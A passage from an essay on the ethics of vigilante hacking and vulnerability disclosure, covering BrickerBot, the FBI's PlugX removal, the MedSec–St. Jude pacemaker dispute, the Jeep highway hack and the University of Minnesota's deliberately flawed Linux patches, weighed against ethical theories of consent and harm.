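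But the attack reached somebody who could make the repair. Both Indian companies restricted access to that channel within days, and the trouble subsided. The US government had issued a public alert about BrickerBot three months earlier, in April, so this is fairly good evidence that an attack can succeed where a warning has failed. The evidence that the attack changed BSNL's spending is weaker. Indian Infrastructure's *Networks of state-run operators witness malware attacks* (2017) reports that the company was investing a billion rupees in security, but BSNL had completed the first half by 12 August, so the programme had probably begun before the attack.

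Janit0r also argued more simply, without relying on deterrence, that a disabled camera can't be used to attack anyone. *Internet Chemotherapy* cites reports by Akamai, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, that it recorded 89 percent fewer very large floods of traffic in early 2017 than a year before, and none in the second quarter. According to *BrickerBot*, by the security company F5, the company had also noticed a lull and guessed that vigilante programs might be responsible, but it lacked the data to confirm this. Besides BrickerBot, another possible cause was Hajime, a program that was blocking criminals' access to similar devices without destroying them.

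Whatever the cause, the lull was short. Akamai recorded a small rise in attacks in the third quarter, and a new botnet called Satori grew rapidly at the end of the year. Janit0r called his work "only a temporary band-aid". F5 pointed out that owners might replace a destroyed device with one just as insecure, and that ten million devices were a tiny part of the 8.4 billion that analysts expected to be in use that year. The fairer comparison would be with the number of insecure devices, which nobody knew.

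SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* quotes Janit0r as worrying that people would stop believing researchers' warnings about dangerous botnets, because the botnets kept vanishing within weeks. If destroying devices removes the danger before the public notices it, buyers have even less reason to demand better products. Janit0r's parting advice was more promising, because most of it would put pressure on the companies that could fix the problem and none of it required destroying other people's devices. He told readers to complain to their providers, to refuse products without guaranteed security updates, and to lobby for safety laws like those for cars. He also wanted the courts to make owners, providers and manufacturers liable for the damage their devices do.

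### Vaccines and chemotherapy

Welchia resembles a vaccine in that a patched computer, like a vaccinated person, is safer and less likely to infect others. But companies test a vaccine on volunteers before they sell it, and a nurse asks about allergies and gives a fixed dose. Welchia's author could hardly have tested it on more than a few of the many combinations of hardware and software in use. Each infected computer then spread the worm to others, so no one controlled how many copies reached a network. Governments sometimes make vaccination compulsory, but legislators debate the rule in public and usually exempt people whom the vaccine would harm.

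Janit0r preferred to compare his work to chemotherapy. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he said that nobody would give such a harsh treatment to a healthy patient, but that the internet had become seriously ill and milder remedies had not worked. The comparison treats the internet as the patient and the devices as its cells. A cancer patient agrees to lose some healthy cells in the hope of living longer, but Janit0r disabled cameras and modems without asking their owners, who, unlike cells, have interests of their own.

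A better comparison might be the slaughter of cattle during an epidemic, in which one farmer loses animals to protect other farms. But there a public authority decides which herds are at risk and often compensates the farmer, whereas Janit0r compensated nobody.

Janit0r also had little control over the effects of his attacks, whereas an oncologist knows who the patient is, watches for side effects and can stop. *Internet Chemotherapy* reports that in March 2017 leaked login details strongly suggested that some of the cameras under attack belonged to airports and other important facilities. Janit0r concluded that he needed better ways to recognise risky targets if he was going to expand. He did expand, and by his own account a few million mobile phone customers in Venezuela lost service that August. Some of them probably needed to make an emergency call.

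### Falk's three theories

Falk (2004), in *Gray Hat Hacking*, considers outsiders who break into other people's systems to patch them, a case similar to an emergency in which doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent. Writing at Purdue University the year after Welchia, Falk concludes that these outsiders are in the wrong under the theories of John Stuart Mill, Kant and Aristotle.

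Falk applies Mill's utilitarianism and argues that nobody can tell whether such a repair will do more good than harm, because the outsider doesn't know the system and may break it. Welchia is a good example. But an act with uncertain results can still be the best one available. Falk adds that the outsider keeps administrators from doing their duty and might get them fired. This argument is much less convincing, because an administrator who has left a patch uninstalled for a month has already neglected that duty, and most home computers have no administrator.

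Falk concedes that, under Kant's theory, the outsider treats administrators as ends, because the aim is to help them. But if everybody followed the same rule, people would constantly break into one another's systems, and nobody's property or privacy would be safe. The concession applies to Welchia, whose author apparently meant to help the people whose computers it entered, but not to BrickerBot, which disabled one person's camera to protect another person's website.

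Aristotle held that acting virtuously means acting towards the right person, at the right time and to the right extent. Falk illustrates this with resuscitation, which is dangerous for a healthy person and useless for someone who died hours ago. Falk argues that an outsider who patches a system never meets this standard, because the break-in may crash the software, there is no good time for a crash, and the administrator will have to check the system afterwards, as Spafford had also pointed out.

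The resuscitation example supports the outsider more than Falk allows. Falk says that breaking a patient's ribs takes the skill too far, but properly performed resuscitation often breaks ribs, and doctors accept this because the patient would otherwise die. An intruder could use the same excuse if the danger was as urgent and nobody could reach the owner. But most of the owners whose machines Welchia entered were at home or at work, and someone could have told them about the patch. Falk still goes too far in calling these uninvited repairs just another form of malicious hacking, because installing a patch on a stranger's computer is not as bad as stealing her files, even if both are wrong.

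### Bellaby and the defence of others

Bellaby (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Hacking Operations*, is more permissive towards private hackers. He starts from self-defence, arguing that someone who sees a stranger under attack may step in without waiting for the police. He extends this from protecting life and physical safety to protecting other vital interests, including privacy, liberty and autonomy. He thinks a state has authority because it protects such interests, so hackers may act in its place when it neglects to do so.

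He attaches several conditions. The state must have been negligent, and an occasional mistake in a generally sound system doesn't count. The hackers' response has to be proportionate to the threat and directed at those responsible for it. They should also hand the problem back to ordinary institutions once those can cope. Bellaby therefore defends the hacker collective Anonymous for attacking the websites of the Tunisian government, which was censoring its citizens during the Arab Spring. Anonymous also released the personal details of passengers on San Francisco's rapid transit system after the system cut off phone service to obstruct a protest. Bellaby condemns that release because the passengers had done nothing wrong.

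Bellaby sets aside break-ins meant to test a system, so he offers no direct support to someone like Morris. His framework fits BrickerBot better, because Janit0r said he was protecting third parties from attacks that governments and providers had failed to prevent. But it's hard to see how the devices' owners could be legitimate targets. Bellaby allows only mild inconvenience to people who could reasonably have acted and didn't. That might cover an owner who ignored repeated advice to change a password and lost the use of a camera for an afternoon, but not a Sierra Tel customer left without a telephone.

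Janit0r's defenders could answer that a device already attacking someone is a threat even if its owner doesn't know it, like a car rolling downhill with nobody at the wheel. This is a reasonable argument for disconnecting a hijacked camera, but it doesn't justify wiping one that is only insecure. Janit0r says he disabled cameras through a weakness that criminals had not yet discovered. Bellaby also wants hackers to publish their aims and let others object before they act. Janit0r gave interviews and passed information to emergency response teams through an intermediary, but he alone decided what to attack.

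### PlugX and what a warrant adds

In his farewell statement Janit0r imagined that governments might one day set up a joint force to disable dangerous devices, though he didn't expect it. In January 2025 the US government announced a more modest operation against PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese state had used to steal information from computers around the world. Many copies were still running after the hackers had lost interest in them. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address from which the hackers had controlled PlugX. Aime and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that between 90,000 and 100,000 other addresses were contacting it every day. They wanted to clean the infected machines because anyone else who took over an abandoned botnet could use it again.

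PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself, and Sekoia could now send that command. Because of the legal risks, Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the FBI tested the command and found that it neither disturbed a computer's normal functions nor collected its owner's files. The FBI then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Internet providers passed on a notice to the owners.

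A judge with no stake in the plan reviewed it before issuing the warrants and could have refused. The warrants limited the FBI to a particular action within a set period and left a public record of who was responsible. Welchia's author and Janit0r were accountable to no one, and their victims had nowhere to complain.

The FBI acted lawfully, but it entered people's computers without their permission, and a warrant is no substitute for the owner's consent. The owners learned of the operation only afterwards, and the court allowed the government to delay announcing it for months, as The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* notes. A warrant also doesn't make a clean-up safe. Welchia would have clogged the same networks even if a court had authorised it. The FBI's clean-up was safe because the FBI had tested it and because the task was simple. Telling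 one known program to delete itself is far more predictable than patching Windows on a stranger's machine.

The operation also left the owners with work to do. PlugX spreads on USB drives, which the simple command doesn't clean. heise online's *Botnet Plug-X* reports that the FBI apparently used only that command. Sekoia had a second method that cleaned the drives, but called it "highly intrusive". The Justice Department advised owners to run antivirus software and install updates to prevent reinfection.

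### PunkSpider's public list

PunkSpider was meant to shame owners into repairing their systems, and it did not alter those systems itself. Raicu's *Making Vulnerabilities Visible* describes it as a tool that constantly scanned the web for vulnerable sites and let anyone search the results by name, type of flaw or severity. One of its creators said in 2021 that owners would fix a flaw quickly once they knew customers and investors could see it. He thought it was time to try something new because warnings had been ignored for years.

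PunkSpider's list of vulnerable websites puts pressure on their operators, who can often make the repair and can decide how and when to do it, whereas BrickerBot mostly hurt people who couldn't repair their devices. As with full disclosure, thieves can use the list too, and the data they steal will usually belong to a site's customers. PunkSpider's creators acknowledged this risk but replied that tools for finding such flaws had always existed. Katie Moussouris, who had announced Microsoft's change of disclosure policy in 2010, likewise argued that the vulnerabilities led to break-ins and that PunkSpider only made them visible. This holds for skilled attackers, who could run their own scans, but less skilled ones get a ready-made list of targets, sorted by how badly each site is exposed.

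PunkSpider also probed sites without asking their operators. Its creators made its visits recognisable and let operators remove their sites from the search results. But operators have to know about PunkSpider to opt out, and those least attentive to security are the least likely to have heard of it.

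## The St. Jude pacemakers and the Jeep on the highway, where lives were at risk

Someone who lost a camera to BrickerBot could buy another, but when a computer that controls a heart or a moving car fails, a person can die within minutes. In August 2016 the security company MedSec publicised flaws in St. Jude's heart implants under a deal that gave it a share of the profits from betting against the manufacturer, but it had tested only equipment it had obtained for that purpose. A year earlier, two researchers with no such deal had disabled a Jeep's transmission in highway traffic.

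### MedSec's deal with a short seller

MedSec had nearly finished assessing pacemakers and defibrillators from the major manufacturers when it concluded that St. Jude Medical's were much less secure than its competitors'. A pacemaker sends the heart small electrical pulses to keep it beating at a suitable rate. An implanted defibrillator detects dangerous rhythms and delivers much stronger shocks to stop them.

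MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, and did not tell St. Jude. A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. If it sells at $100 and buys back at $90, it keeps $10 a share, minus fees.

Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reprints the main part, which describes one attack that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery. Both relied on weaknesses in the home monitor, a bedside device that collects data from the implant and sends it to the patient's doctors. Muddy Waters believed that unskilled hackers could attack from about 50 feet away. It saw a strong possibility that St. Jude would have to recall products that brought in 46 percent of its revenue and stop selling them for at least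 two years. St. Jude's shares fell as much as 10 percent that day, according to Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016).

MedSec had bought its monitors second-hand and obtained the equipment doctors use to program implants through a licensed physician, so the dispute was about disclosure rather than intrusion. Muddy Waters argued that patients had a right to know about the flaws, and it withheld the technical details that attackers would need. It doubted that approaching St. Jude privately would work, because serious flaws remained even after the Department of Homeland Security investigated the company's devices in 2014. SecurityWeek reported that MedSec's chief executive feared St. Jude would cover up the problem, though MedSec admitted that the deal was good for its business.

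St. Jude called the allegations irresponsible and misleading, and accused the two firms of frightening patients unnecessarily, according to TechNation. *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report* (Newmarker, 2016) reports that the company also said its implants could communicate over only about seven feet. In September it sued both firms for defamation. St. Jude's chief executive said he wanted to stop others from profiting in the same way, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2016).

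### Which claims held up

Five days after the report appeared, researchers at the University of Michigan challenged an important piece of its evidence. The university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) explains that they had reproduced the error messages Muddy Waters presented as signs of a successful attack. A defibrillator gives the same messages when its wires aren't connected to a heart, as on a laboratory bench. The Michigan team therefore called the report inconclusive, though not false.

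Muddy Waters' lawyers then hired the security consultancy Bishop Fox, which found the claims "by and large, accurate", according to Lincoln Daily News. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a paid member of the team, describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The team watched MedSec use an altered home monitor to make a defibrillator deliver shocks, which they measured with a meter attached to its wires. They then altered another monitor themselves and used it to send the defibrillator commands from several feet away. This took less than three hours and required only a laptop and cheap tools.

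The defendants had paid for this evidence, but the FDA, which had no stake in the lawsuit, confirmed in January 2017 that the home monitor had security flaws, as RAPS reported.

Muddy Waters' predictions were less accurate. Fortune (2017) reported that by January the security flaws had led to no recall or halt to sales, and that Abbott Laboratories had completed its $25 billion purchase of St. Jude, which Muddy Waters had thought the news could wreck. A government advisory on the monitor, now published by CISA, credited MedSec with the discovery but described an attack as requiring a high level of skill. The FDA classified a later software update as a recall, but doctors could install it without removing the pacemaker.

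### Profit from disclosure

The mix of true findings and exaggerated consequences is roughly what one would expect given how MedSec was earning its money. A bug bounty pays for a report that a company can use to repair its product, whereas a short seller profits when investors get scared. The short seller would have earned nothing here if St. Jude had quietly fixed the flaws first, and it had a reason to describe the danger in the most alarming terms it could defend.

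Short selling can still pay for useful research that a manufacturer would rather not fund. The risk of losing money or being sued over false claims gives a short seller some reason to be accurate, but not much. St. Jude's shares fell within hours, while the FDA took more than four months to confirm the flaws, so a fund could have taken its profit long before the confirmation.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), sent to Abbott that April, makes MedSec's distrust of St. Jude seem more reasonable. In 2014, outside experts hired by St. Jude had identified a universal unlock code in its defibrillators as a hazard. St. Jude had treated the code purely as a safety feature because it allowed access in an emergency. Easy access was sensible, since, as Green notes, emergency room doctors can't stop to look for a password. But the company never assessed the risk of someone else using the code, and it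 rated several other risks as acceptable when the experts had said they were not under control. Green's team found that a universal code still worked in 2016.

St. Jude had already received a private warning and mishandled it. MedSec could still have set a publication date and gone privately to the FDA, which can seize products and refuse approvals. Muddy Waters gave the agency a version of the report only when it was also telling investors. The FDA had advised researchers to work with manufacturers, according to HIPAA Journal, but that advice would not have prevented MedSec from involving the regulator as well.

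Publicity may have made the repair faster. St. Jude fully released new software for the monitors on 9 January 2017, about four and a half months after the report. However, the FDA complained in a letter that the company had not confirmed it had finished the tests needed to show that the change worked and did not harm the device. The FDA didn't say why, but a company whose share price and reputation depend on a quick repair has an obvious reason to hurry, and a rushed pacemaker repair can be as dangerous as a late one.

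### What a repair can cost

The pacemakers needed their own update, which the FDA approved in August 2017 for about 465,000 devices in the United States. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the agency's notice. The update made each pacemaker check that any equipment communicating with it was authorised. Patients had to visit a clinic for the installation, which took about three minutes. Meanwhile, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats a minute.

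The notice lists the rates at which earlier St. Jude updates had gone wrong. Multiplying those rates by 465,000 gives the number of failures to expect if every patient received the update.

| What goes wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected among 465,000 pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old software reloads | 0.161% | About 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
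| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

A doctor who notices either of the first two problems can usually correct it. The 14 complete failures are serious, but nobody knew how many attacks to weigh against them. The FDA had no reports of anyone being harmed through these security flaws.

Assume a complete failure is as dangerous as a successful attack. The update is then worth installing, on average, if more than 14 of the 465,000 patients, or about one in 33,000, would otherwise suffer an attack during the remaining life of their pacemakers. But a pacemaker that fails in a clinic is less dangerous than one that fails at home. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, the FDA advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing equipment was available. If doctors there could prevent nine in ten of the injuries from failures, stopping just two attacks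 would make the update worthwhile.

A small chance of a large attack also adds to the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack on 10,000 patients means ten victims on average, even though the most likely number is zero. Green considered a mass attack, perhaps through the manufacturer's servers, but stressed that this was hypothetical and that MedSec had not claimed to have found a way to do it.

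Whether the update is worth installing also varies between patients. It carries a one-time risk, while the risk of an attack adds up over the years a patient has the pacemaker. Someone whose pacemaker is due for replacement next spring therefore has less to gain from the update than someone who received one last month. The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

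*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which a quarter of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The other three-quarters left the clinic with the flaw still there. The lack of failures is only mildly reassuring, because at the rate in the notice, even 10,000 updates would probably produce no complete failures. A study would have to be very large to show that the danger was lower than expected.

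None of this counts against MedSec in particular, because a private report would have led to a similar update with similar risks. Going public instead of telling only St. Jude mainly affected how quickly the repair came and how many people were frightened in the meantime.

### What an alarm can cost, and Scenario A

A cardiologist on MedSec's board was advising his patients to unplug their home monitors when Muddy Waters published its report. Thomas Crawford, the cardiologist on the Michigan team, told patients to keep using theirs. He said home monitoring reduces several kinds of medical complication, and that some studies had found fewer deaths with it than with office check-ups alone. Nobody seems to have counted how many patients followed the advice to unplug. If, hypothetically, 10,000 had done so and one in a thousand had died as a result, the warning would have caused ten deaths even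 if nobody had attacked a device.

A patient who had followed the earlier advice to unplug her monitor would also have missed St. Jude's January repair until she plugged the monitor in again. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) recounts that St. Jude sent the repair to the monitors automatically, and that the FDA told patients to keep them connected so that they would receive it.

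Kohno and colleagues use their Scenario A to isolate the harm that alarm causes. They imagine an implant that nobody can patch and nobody will ever attack. The researchers who find the flaw can tell everyone or no one, because a warning to all the relevant doctors would leak. New patients are still receiving the device.

A consequentialist would keep quiet about the flaw. The three researchers reach that answer on every measure of well-being they consider, but they have to assume that most patients would prefer not to know. A deontologist would disclose the flaw, because patients have a right to informed consent.

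Muddy Waters appealed to the same right to know. That right is a good reason to tell patients, but a strict Kantian would still object to the deal. If MedSec's motive was money, its disclosure was not a moral act, even though patients were entitled to the information. And if the profit depended on frightening patients, the two firms were using them as a means to lower St. Jude's share price.

Scenario A leaves out the risk of attack, but adding it makes less difference to the consequentialist than one might expect. Take a patient who would live 15 years with the implant and five without it. If she has it removed, she loses ten years for certain. If she keeps it, the worst an attacker can do is kill her at once, and she loses all 15. Removal gives her a longer expected life only if the chance of an immediate fatal attack is more than two-thirds. A moderate risk of attack is therefore no reason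 for her to give up the implant, though the warning might still help her in other ways, such as by prompting her to keep strangers at a distance.

A safe replacement would matter far more. In June 2019 the FDA announced that some Medtronic insulin pumps had a flaw that would let an intruder change their settings. Menon reports that no update could remove the risk, so the case resembles Scenario A, but Medtronic was still in business and recalled 11 models. Patients could act on the warning by replacing their pump, and they could keep using the old one until the replacement came. A consequentialist could therefore support the warning without appealing to rights.

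A real risk of attack complicates the deontological answer too. Kohno and colleagues note that if publication led to more attacks, the researchers would have to consider the victims' rights. The three also admit that real researchers would have more than two choices. For example, they could leave the decision to the FDA, or work with doctors on wording that informs patients without scaring them into surgery. In September 2019, members of an FDA advisory committee stressed the need for clear and consistent communication about such flaws, according to the FDA. Kohno had faced this problem himself when he helped find flaws in a wireless implant in 2008.

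### The Jeep on Interstate 64

In 2013, Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, who worked on vehicle safety at the security firm IOActive, used laptops wired to cars' computers to jerk the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape (GBH, 2015). A carmaker could object that these attacks required physical access, which would also let someone cut a brake hose. By 2015, the two could reach a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its cellular connection.

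They demonstrated this on Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired* who had volunteered to drive the Jeep. He was doing 70 miles an hour on a highway in St. Louis when the two hackers, about ten miles away, began tampering with the air conditioning, radio and wipers. Then they cut the transmission. According to his account, quoted in Hot Air's *How hackers can remotely kill a car doing 70 mph* (2015), the accelerator stopped working just as he reached a long overpass with no shoulder, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl. Drivers lined up behind him and honked as they passed, and he saw an 18-wheel truck approaching in his mirror.

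Greenberg rolled down an exit ramp and got the transmission working again by switching the ignition off and on. He then found an empty lot where he "could safely continue the experiment" (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*), so a safer place had been available that same day.

*Wired* published the story on 21 July 2015. By 24 July Chrysler had begun a recall and the federal road safety regulator was investigating it. Miller said he and Valasek had told Chrysler about the flaw the previous October. The company had already produced a patch, but owners had to go to a website and arrange the installation themselves. The timing suggests that publicity led to the recall within three days, after a private report had failed to do so in nine months. Two senators also introduced a bill on car security that week, according to PBS, though they had presumably drafted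 it before the story came out.

But Miller and Valasek could also have attacked from ten miles away on a closed track, and Greenberg could still have felt the accelerator stop working at 70 miles an hour. *Wired* would still have had a first-hand account, a video and a named manufacturer. It was also the first time that the pair had named the company and shown a wireless attack, which made the story important wherever they filmed it. The highway traffic added suspense and perhaps some readers, but it otherwise showed only that a car stalled on an overpass is dangerous, which people already knew.

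Publicity has some value if it gets cars repaired, so one can't dismiss the suspense altogether. Chrysler might have found a test on a track easier to ignore, as a stunt under ideal conditions, though it had to answer for a flaw in cars already on the road wherever the video was filmed. Greenberg also watched Miller locate vulnerable vehicles in Texas, California and Michigan over the internet. This probing was uninvited and raises a question of privacy, but it showed the extent of the problem better than anything that happened on the overpass, and it did not stop anyone's car.

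When Miller and Valasek later learned to turn the Jeep's steering wheel at speed, they tested the attack on remote roads, and in one test the Jeep ended up in a muddy ditch. Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* quotes Valasek as telling *Wired* that if they had turned the wheel on the highway the year before, "You'd be dead."

Nobody was hurt on the overpass, but that was partly luck. Kohno and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers scan the internet for results that will help them publish a paper, knowing that the scan may crash some machines. No machines crash, and they ask whether a conference should treat the paper differently from one whose researchers took the same risk and shut down insulin pumps in hospitals. Anyone judging the decision by what the researchers knew when they made it would have to treat the two papers alike.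 By that standard the Jeep test was wrong, because it put strangers at risk for a benefit the researchers could largely have gotten in an empty lot.

### Danger to life and the limits of the analogy

People who defend a public-spirited attack argue that a small harm now prevents a larger one later. Morris's worm disrupted people's work for a few days, and BrickerBot ruined their modems, but defenders could argue that the victims would recover. They can't argue that if a truck hits a stalled car or a pacemaker stops in a patient who depends on it. These attacks also have no mild version to try first. A tester who misjudges something, as Morris misjudged how fast his worm would spread, can restore a computer from a backup but can't undo a collision.

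Consent is harder to obtain too. Greenberg agreed to drive the Jeep, but Miller and Valasek decided to send him onto the highway, according to Decipher's *Hacker History*. The people behind him didn't know about the test and hadn't agreed to it. A company can permit an outsider to attack its servers, but neither a carmaker nor a driver can consent for everyone else on the road.

People who test such products seldom need to endanger anyone, because they can buy their own to test. Anyone with enough money can buy a Jeep, and MedSec's home monitors cost no more than $35 each, whereas an outsider can't buy a private copy of a bank's website. The argument that only a live test is adequate is therefore weakest for many of the products where such a test could kill someone.

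Hospital networks are harder to test, because they combine equipment from many suppliers and an outsider can't easily build a copy. But testers can still learn a lot by examining one device at a time. In January 2025 CISA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that displays a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and other vital signs. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function that copied files onto the monitor from a remote computer. CISA concluded that the function wasn't a way to install updates, because the code lacked the usual means of tracking which version a device was running. CISA could establish this by reading the code, without touching a monitor attached to a patient.

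The FDA issued its own warning on the same day and knew of no injuries. Its *Cybersecurity* page lists alerts going back to 2013, and the agency doesn't know of any patient hurt by a cybersecurity incident, or any attack aimed at a device in clinical use, in any of those cases. Menon counts 18 alerts up to January 2025 and classes 17 of the vulnerabilities as highly severe, a rating based on what an attacker could do, not on how likely an attack is. The record suggests that attacks on patients are rare, but it doesn't prove that there have been none, since a doctor might attribute a death to heart disease and never examine the pacemaker.

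### When silence costs lives

Keeping quiet about a flaw can also kill, though a manufacturer could take all this as a reason for researchers to do so. St. Jude provides an example unrelated to hacking. Some of its defibrillators had batteries in which lithium deposits could cause a short circuit and drain the power without warning. The supplier had given the company evidence of this, yet St. Jude repeatedly recorded that the cause could not be determined. In November 2014 it told its medical advisory board that the fault had caused no serious injuries or deaths, although it had already examined the device of a patient who had died.

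St. Jude kept distributing defibrillators with these batteries until October 2016. Doctors and patients did not learn of the problem until that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It reports two deaths and 841 returned devices out of nearly 400,000 sold. A patient who knew of the fault could have asked for closer monitoring or a replacement.

Publishing the details of the battery fault did not help anyone cause it, whereas revealing how to stop a pacemaker could help an attacker harm a patient. That is a reason to withhold the method, as MedSec did, and perhaps to delay publication while a patch is being prepared, but not to keep the danger from the regulator and the patients' doctors. The two deaths do not support tests like the one on the highway either. Spafford would excuse a break-in to get a dying patient's records when nobody could give permission, but a letter could have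 warned the people who needed to know about St. Jude's batteries.

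## The flawed patches sent to Linux by University of Minnesota researchers

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, used false names to send deliberately flawed patches to Linux. They wanted to know whether the people who review changes to Linux would notice the flaws. Anyone may send a patch, so they didn't have to break in, and unlike the Jeep test, their experiment put nobody's life at risk. But they had to deceive the people who maintain Linux, many of them unpaid.

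### How strangers change Linux

Linux is an operating system whose core, the kernel, runs on billions of devices, including Android phones. The kernel's code is public, and more than 22,000 people have contributed to it. Someone who wants to change the code emails a patch to the maintainers of the relevant part. The maintainers read the patch, sometimes run automated checks, and add it to the kernel if they think it is sound. They generally don't verify who sent it.

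Wu and Lu argue in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* that a malicious stranger could plant a vulnerability by submitting a patch. Many vulnerabilities arise only when several conditions occur together. For example, one part of a program may release a piece of memory that another part continues to use, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. Wu and Lu counted more than 6,000 places in the Linux kernel where some but not all of the conditions for this kind of flaw were present. A patch of a few lines could fix a real but minor defect and also add the missing condition. The fix would look sensible to a reviewer, because the code that makes it dangerous may be elsewhere in the kernel's 28 million lines. Wu and Lu called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

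Programmers trying to fix Linux had already introduced vulnerabilities by accident, including one that stayed in Linux for five years. Wu and Lu collected 138 vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced. They also compared the memory flaws that reviewers had caught since 2015 with those they had missed. Reviewers had caught about 57 percent in the baseline group, but only 19 percent where the danger depended on parts of the kernel running at the same time. The true rates are probably lower, since nobody can count undiscovered flaws. Wu and Lu got all of this from existing records, without deceiving anyone.

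### Five patches from two false accounts

Wu and Lu wrote three patches for the experiment, each changing fewer than five lines. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), they describe their safeguard, which was to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. They wrote that the maintainers agreed in all three cases and that the flawed patches never got beyond email.

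The researchers released details of the patches in the spring of 2021, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference that had accepted their paper, reviewed them. IEEE S&P (2021) counted five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One was unrelated, and the researchers had sent it from one of those addresses by accident. Three had real flaws, and the maintainers accepted none of them, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. The fifth was valid and went into Linux.

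According to the news site LWN, which destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, Wu and Lu meant the valid patch to be flawed too, but made a mistake. If both accounts are right, a patch designed to plant a bug got into the kernel and was harmless only because of that mistake. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that none of the experimental patches made it past review, which is hard to reconcile with the conference's account.

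The experiment also revealed little about Linux. The conference found no convincing evidence in it for the paper's main claims and called parts of the authors' description misleading. Three patches would have been too few in any case, since a reviewer who catches half of all flawed patches will miss three in a row one time in eight.

### The ethics board, the ban and the apology

American universities have ethics boards that review research on human subjects. Wu and Lu didn't consult theirs before the experiment, because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. The conference's reviewers ranked the paper in the top 5 percent of submissions. One of them briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it.

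When the researchers posted a summary of their paper on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues asked the conference to reconsider. They pointed out that there was no public record of which patches were malicious, and that automated systems might copy a flawed patch into other versions of Linux without its correction. The conference's chairs asked the researchers to consult the ethics board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. In *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, Wheeler (2021) called it "a *huge* no-no" to experiment first and ask the board later. The conference eventually agreed that this had been a mistake, and found that the researchers had told the board too little about what they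 did.

In April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a student in Lu's group, sent Linux more patches. They were poor, and came from an unrelated project that used a new tool to look for bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, suspected another experiment. Pakki protested that this was close to slander. On 21 April, in an email headed *[PATCH] SUNRPC* (Greg KH, 2021), Kroah-Hartman banned all future contributions from the university and said he would remove the earlier ones.

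The flawed patches came from Gmail addresses, so a ban on university addresses could not have stopped them. Ts'o (2021), another kernel developer, gave a better reason for the ban in the same discussion. He argued that if the ethics board thought such experiments were outside its responsibility, nobody at the university would prevent the next one, so the whole university had to be held responsible for them.

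The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said the next day that Pakki's patches appeared to be honest. Developers still reviewed the university's earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that, of 435 contributions, they found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. Later changes had already fixed another 25, 12 no longer mattered, nine predated the research group, and one author asked them to remove a contribution. In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Wheeler noted that the board had thanked 85 developers for this work. The 39 faulty contributions are better evidence that reviewers miss mistakes than anything in the experiment, although some may not have been security flaws.

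Lu, Wu and Pakki apologised on 24 April. Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, saying they did not want to benefit from an improper study or leave it as a model for others. Cook (2021) replied for the Linux side on 9 May in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, thanking the group for its apology and for the bugs it had fixed over the years. Machek (2021), a developer, had reasonably asked in the same discussion whether the Linux side owed the university an apology too, since Kroah-Hartman was still accusing it of bad faith on 29 April, a week after the board had cleared the recent patches.

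### A known weakness and unpaid reviewers

Wu and Lu argued in their defence that the weakness was real, that no user had been harmed, and that users had a right to know the risk. Lu (2021) explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* that they could not ask permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". They also cited a precedent from 2013, when Lu and other researchers showed that malicious software could get past Apple's reviewers. They said Apple soon strengthened its system.

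One outsider, Giacomo Tesio, answered the apology by calling the experiment "not just ethical, but noble and brave". He thought the corporations behind Linux were blaming the researchers to hide their own failures. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, replied that people review patches in the evening in their spare time, and that everybody already knew Linux needed more reviewers.

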